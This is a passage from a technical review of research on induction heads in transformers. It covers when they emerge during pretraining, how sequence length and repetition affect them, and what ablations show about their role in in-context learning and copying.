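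The models didn't get better at identifying the players' strategies as the history grew from 100 to 1,000 rounds, and often got worse. A maximum-likelihood method identified every strategy at every length, so even the shortest histories contained enough information. These results are compatible with the apparently opposite finding of Dai and colleagues because the tasks differ, and a model can assign good probabilities to the next token without being able to name the process that produced the sequence.

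When the models had to predict only the next move from the true history, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 93.3% of the time in its reasoning mode and 52.5% in its chat mode. GPT-5 scored 82.5%. The rules were deterministic and depended only on the opponent's last move, so a few rounds were enough to show how a player would respond to each move. The gap between DeepSeek's two modes suggests that much of the success came from working through the history in writing, so the higher score is weak evidence of what attention heads compute when they predict a single token.

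Wang and colleagues also had models continue random Markov sequences of order 1 to 8. The models' performance fell as the order rose, while the performance of an n-gram estimator that counted only within the given sequence stayed fairly stable. Neither longer sequences nor explicit transition rules prevented the decline. The models therefore had trouble both inferring and applying high-order rules.

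Continuations are also easy to misjudge. Of 282 strategies the models misidentified in the two-player game, 41.8% still produced moves in almost exactly the right proportions. A test of token frequencies alone would have counted these as successes.

### What matching predictions leave open

Soft context matching and a fitted linear predictor can give similar probabilities by different methods, so outputs alone may not distinguish them. Dai and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to read each candidate algorithm's intermediate results from the residual stream of Qwen-3-1.7B. They then changed the residual stream at the last position to match a different sequence and checked whether the prediction changed accordingly.

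The probes recovered bigram predictions from the model on both of the contrasting processes. On the fast, clear process, changing this information worked nearly as well as changing the estimate of the hidden state. On the slow, noisy process, changing it had almost no effect on the output, so a model can contain a bigram estimate that it doesn't use. Changing the linear predictor's output had the most consistent effect across both processes.

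Some of the interventions failed for simpler reasons. On the slow process, replacing the whole vector in the first three layers didn't redirect the prediction, even though a probe could already read the hidden-state estimate there. Later layers can still read the original sequence from all the other positions, so the replacement removes little of the information they use. The same early replacement worked on the fast process, where the last token nearly determines the prediction.

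In OLMo-2-1B, even replacing the whole vector failed. Replacing it after the last layer reproduces the model's normal output for the other sequence. If that output doesn't match the optimal prediction, the model predicts badly even without the replacement, which its accuracy had already shown.

Dai and colleagues conclude that pretrained models fit a predictor to a short window of recent tokens, using something like gradient descent, instead of tracking the hidden state optimally. The claim about the window is well supported for the processes they tested. The claim about the fitting procedure is less certain, because their candidate procedures don't include the soft matching that an induction head can perform. Their interventions also act on the whole residual stream, so they don't show which attention heads supplied the information.

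## Induction heads in pretrained language models

Many of the patterns that predict the next token are the same in every document, so a language model can store them in its weights. Induction heads help with what is particular to one document, such as the names of its characters. Researchers have studied when these heads form in language models and what happens without them. Few experiments test whether the heads average over several earlier matches, as a statistical induction head does.

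### The bump in the loss

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, roughly 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. The loss curve has a small bump in that window, where the loss briefly falls faster. There is no equivalent of the unigram plateau before the bump, probably because the model is still learning other things about the text.

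They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. In models of very different sizes, this difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in the same window and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

The change is visible on single tokens in the opening of the first Harry Potter novel. After the bump, models got much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs repeatedly. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs". A head would make this mistake whether it copied the last match or counted all the matches.

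One-layer models formed no induction heads, as the theory for Markov chains predicts. Olsson and colleagues then let each attention head mix the previous token's key into the current one, which made a separate previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is good evidence that one-layer models had failed because they lacked this access to the previous token.

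The evidence that induction heads cause most in-context learning in large models is weaker. For those models, Olsson and colleagues had only 15 snapshots and no ablations (experiments that switch off parts of a network). They also point out that at this moment models might learn to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms.

### An equation for the time of emergence

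Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2 models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They also analysed six models from Pythia, an open model family with published checkpoints from early in training, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they located the point where the highest prefix-matching score of any head begins to rise. With B sequences of T tokens per update, the fit over 35 models is

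updates before emergence ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × T^0.62).

| Sequences per update | Tokens per sequence | Predicted updates | Predicted training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 170 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. A figure such as 2.5 billion tokens therefore depends on the training setup.

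Including model size did not improve the prediction. The fitted exponent for model size was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.125. The largest model is about 140 times the size of the smallest, so within this interval the number of updates could still differ between the two by a factor of up to 1.9.

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed training tokens. This overstates their equation's accuracy, because both quantities contain the factor B × T. When they predicted updates for models left out of the fit, the equation explained between 77% and 93% of the variance. The batch exponent is also uncertain, since it averaged 0.47 instead of 0.37 in fits to six of the configurations, repeated with three random seeds. The GPT-2 models all used the same peak learning rate, so the equation leaves out a setting that strongly affects the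 length of plateaus in small transformers.

### Longer sequences shorten the wait

Sequence length has the opposite effect to the one the Markov chain theory predicts. In the reduced transformer of Gibson and colleagues, when every position is scored, lengthening sequences from 128 to 1,024 tokens makes the plateau about four times as long. According to the equation for text, the same change makes induction heads appear after about a quarter as many updates.

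A longer passage of text keeps adding repeated names and phrases, whereas nearly all the transitions of a random three-state chain appear within a few dozen tokens. Aoyama and colleagues also point out that longer sequences put more tokens into each update, which should make the gradient less noisy. The theory of the reduced transformer leaves out this noise because it uses average gradients. Larger batches reduce the noise too, and the benefit fades as expected. In Aoyama and colleagues' runs, the time of emergence changed little beyond 128 sequences per update.

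Longer sequences also make the right match harder to find because they contain more positions. In experiments by Zucchet and co-authors on recalling paired items, this effect dominated, and longer sequences delayed learning. Some of the longest-context runs by Aoyama and colleagues show signs of a similar delay, and the team suggests that its equation may hold only until longer sequences stop helping. The two results may therefore describe different ranges of the same process, but nobody has varied sequence length while holding repetition and the number of tokens per update constant.

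### How often pairs repeat, and how reliably

Aoyama and colleagues measure repetition with two quantities, frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is the share of these repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as at an earlier occurrence. In the sequence A B A C A B B A, five of the eight tokens are repeats, and two of those five begin a pair that appeared earlier, so the frequency is 0.63 and the reliability is 0.4.

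They trained 60 small models on 64-token sequences generated from the bigram statistics of web text, with 10,000 possible tokens. In the second half of each sequence, they forced both quantities to chosen values. The best prefix-matching score reached one half at about

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

Induction heads require a reliability of 0.37 to form at a frequency of 0.1, and 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01. Reliability matters more than frequency. At a reliability of 0.1, no induction heads formed at any frequency.

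Random Markov chains with few states lie far inside the favourable region. In a three-state chain, at least 90 of the 99 pairs in a 100-token sequence repeat an earlier pair, so both quantities exceed 0.9. Ordinary text lies outside the region. With the GPT-2 tokenizer, 1,024-token passages of the web text have a frequency of 0.46 and a reliability of 0.14, below the 0.21 that the formula requires, yet induction heads formed on this text.

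Average reliability probably hides important differences between tokens. Aoyama and colleagues applied the same reliability to every token, but in a story the surname after "Mrs" may repeat almost every time, while the word after "the" rarely does. A few reliable tokens could be enough to train the head. The boundary also marks where the score reaches one half, so weaker heads can form below it.

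Aoyama and colleagues also varied the proportion of natural passages that contain a repeated pair. With more repetition, the heads developed faster once they had started. They also tended to start earlier, but the rank correlation of −0.64 was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that repetition doesn't affect the starting point. However, a correlation of that size in a handful of models leaves the question open, and under the Markov chain theory, heads should start earlier when transitions are more informative.

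They also generated sequences from matrices whose rows were all identical. No head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability at 0.9. This fits the theory, in which such chains do not encourage matching. But some models still copied repeated tokens by other measures. The test is also confounded, because the forced repetition itself makes the current token informative.

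### N-grams of the corpus and n-grams of the prompt

Transformers trained on fresh Markov chains go through stages in how they use the statistics of the prompt, which in text would include how often "Dursley" follows "Mrs" in one particular story. The clearest evidence that language models go through n-gram stages is instead about statistics of the whole training corpus, which a model can store in its weights.

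In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained a 160-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. He compared its predictions with those of rules based on counts from the training data. For each of the last few tokens, a rule either requires that exact token, ignores it, or accepts any token in its place. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed exactly these words, and another allows any word in place of "tired".

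Early in training, the model's predictions moved closer to all the rules. They then moved away from rules using up to four tokens of context, while continuing to approach rules using six or seven. This order, from short to long contexts, matches the Markov chain results. The changes were more gradual, and Nguyen describes them as a kind of curriculum, without separate plateaus. A model can learn the many contexts in a corpus at different times, so an average over them could look smooth even if the model learned each one suddenly.

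By the end of training, the rules often gave the same most likely token as the model:

| Tokens of context allowed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest of all rules | 30.0% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 78.0% |
| Closest rule that keeps only the latest tokens | 30.0% | 52.2% | 61.5% | 65.6% |
| Longest context found in the training data | 30.0% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 56.7% |

The 78% is generous because, for each prediction, Nguyen picked from up to 378 rules the one closest to the model's output. The last row uses one fixed method, so it better indicates how well corpus n-grams alone would predict the model's choices. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia, the closest rule agreed with the model 68% of the time.

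Nguyen sets in-context learning aside. A similar test for prompt statistics would compare the predictions of early checkpoints with unigram, bigram and trigram estimates from the prompt, using random tokens so that the model couldn't rely on statistics learned in training. The small amount of in-context learning before the bump, under 0.15 nats, could come from token frequencies in the prompt, which would correspond to the unigram stage, but Olsson and colleagues did not test this.

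### What models lose without induction heads

Olsson and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time in small models. In the models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning, which the team measured as the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500. Many later researchers have instead used "in-context learning" to mean solving a task from a few examples in the prompt.

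In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested both meanings on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced one head's output with its average from unshuffled prompts, and measured how much the replacement raised the probability of the right answer.

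The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by only 5–15% in the others. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores therefore also removes some that carry function vectors, which can make induction heads look more important than they are.

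Yin and Steinhardt corrected for this by sparing the top 2% of the other kind in each ablation. They replaced between 1% and 20% of heads with their average outputs and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt:

| Measure | Without induction heads | Without function-vector heads |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on tasks, models above 1 billion parameters | about the same as removing random heads | much lower |
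| Accuracy on tasks, 70 million parameters | similar loss for both kinds | similar loss for both kinds |
| Loss difference between tokens 50 and 500, models above 345 million | larger effect | smaller effect |

The last row is the most relevant to Markov chains because it measures how much the model gains from a longer context. Induction heads matter more on this measure, although the difference shrinks in larger models. In models below 160 million parameters, neither kind of head had much more effect than random heads. This seems to conflict with the earlier result for small models, but those models had no MLPs and fewer layers, so other parts had less chance to compensate.

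Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads in the Pythia models appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens), and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Aoyama and colleagues' equation predicts that induction heads start to emerge at about step 390, which is reasonably consistent with this finding given that Yin and Steinhardt used only eight checkpoints.

Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads help function-vector heads develop. Ablations at the end of training can't test this, because the induction heads may have helped earlier in training.

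The change resembles the one in small transformers trained on a fixed set of chains, where a task vector replaces the induction head's matching step. Those transformers get worse at predicting new chains as this happens, whereas Pythia's accuracy on the tasks kept rising. But the tasks may rely on knowledge from training, such as translations, so we can't tell from the rise whether Pythia also got better at counting transitions in unfamiliar sequences.

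### Copying tokens and copying words

A word often consists of several tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that some heads copy single tokens and others copy whole words. Suppose the tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". A token induction head raises the probability of the next token only. A head that raises the probability of "ax" before the model has produced "w" is probably copying the whole word. Feucht and colleagues call this a concept induction head. It tends to attend to the end of the word, where models often store its meaning.

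The experiments tested four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters on lists of ten words, which the model had to copy, translate or otherwise convert. In Llama-2-7b, switching off concept heads reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but left verbatim copying intact. Switching off token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy random tokens, but it could still translate. It could still copy English words after either ablation, since it could do so by meaning or token by token. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, and the results for token heads in Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

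With 32 token induction heads switched off, about 3% of all attention heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it should have copied, and Llama-3-8b replaced a Python loop with a shorter equivalent expression. These results show that token induction heads contribute the exact wording.

None of these ablations distinguishes counting from copying, because each item in the lists and repeated passages has only one correct continuation. A direct test would be to switch off token induction heads while a model reads a random Markov chain, and check whether the model's predictions fall back from bigram to unigram estimates. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads would serve as a control.

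### Limits of the comparison

Vocabulary size is the most obvious difference. A three-state chain has nine transition probabilities, and 100 tokens provide 99 observations of them. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2.5 billion pairs, but a 1,024-token prompt contains at most 1,023. A language model therefore has to combine counts from the prompt with stored statistics, as in the trigger-token task of Bietti and colleagues. So the best smoothing for text may differ considerably from the pseudo-counts and soft matching that D'Angelo and colleagues found on chains.

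Token frequencies are also much more skewed in text than in random chains. Aoyama and colleagues found in synthetic data that skew can help induction heads form. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, the heads formed only when token frequencies followed Zipf's law (a few tokens account for most occurrences) and the tokens also fell into groups with similar continuations.

Text mixes many overlapping tasks, so the average loss can hide a plateau in any one of them. In a model with 32 layers, other heads may also compensate when researchers ablate the induction heads, whereas a two-layer network with one head per layer has no spare heads. If ablation has little effect in a large model, that is therefore poor evidence that the induction heads do nothing.

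| Finding on Markov chains | Status in language models trained on text |
|---|---|
| One layer is not enough without access to the previous token | Confirmed |
| The induction head forms abruptly and the loss drops | Confirmed, but without a clear plateau beforehand |
| Longer sequences delay the head | Contradicted over most tested lengths, with signs of a delay at the longest |
| Models use short contexts before long ones | Confirmed for corpus statistics, not tested for prompt statistics |
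| The head averages over all earlier matches | Not tested by ablation |
| Attention heads smooth sparse counts by soft matching or pseudo-counts | Not tested |
| Useful token frequencies slow the learning of transitions | Not tested |
| Memorization replaces the induction head when there are few training chains | Not tested, though some heads do lose their induction scores |
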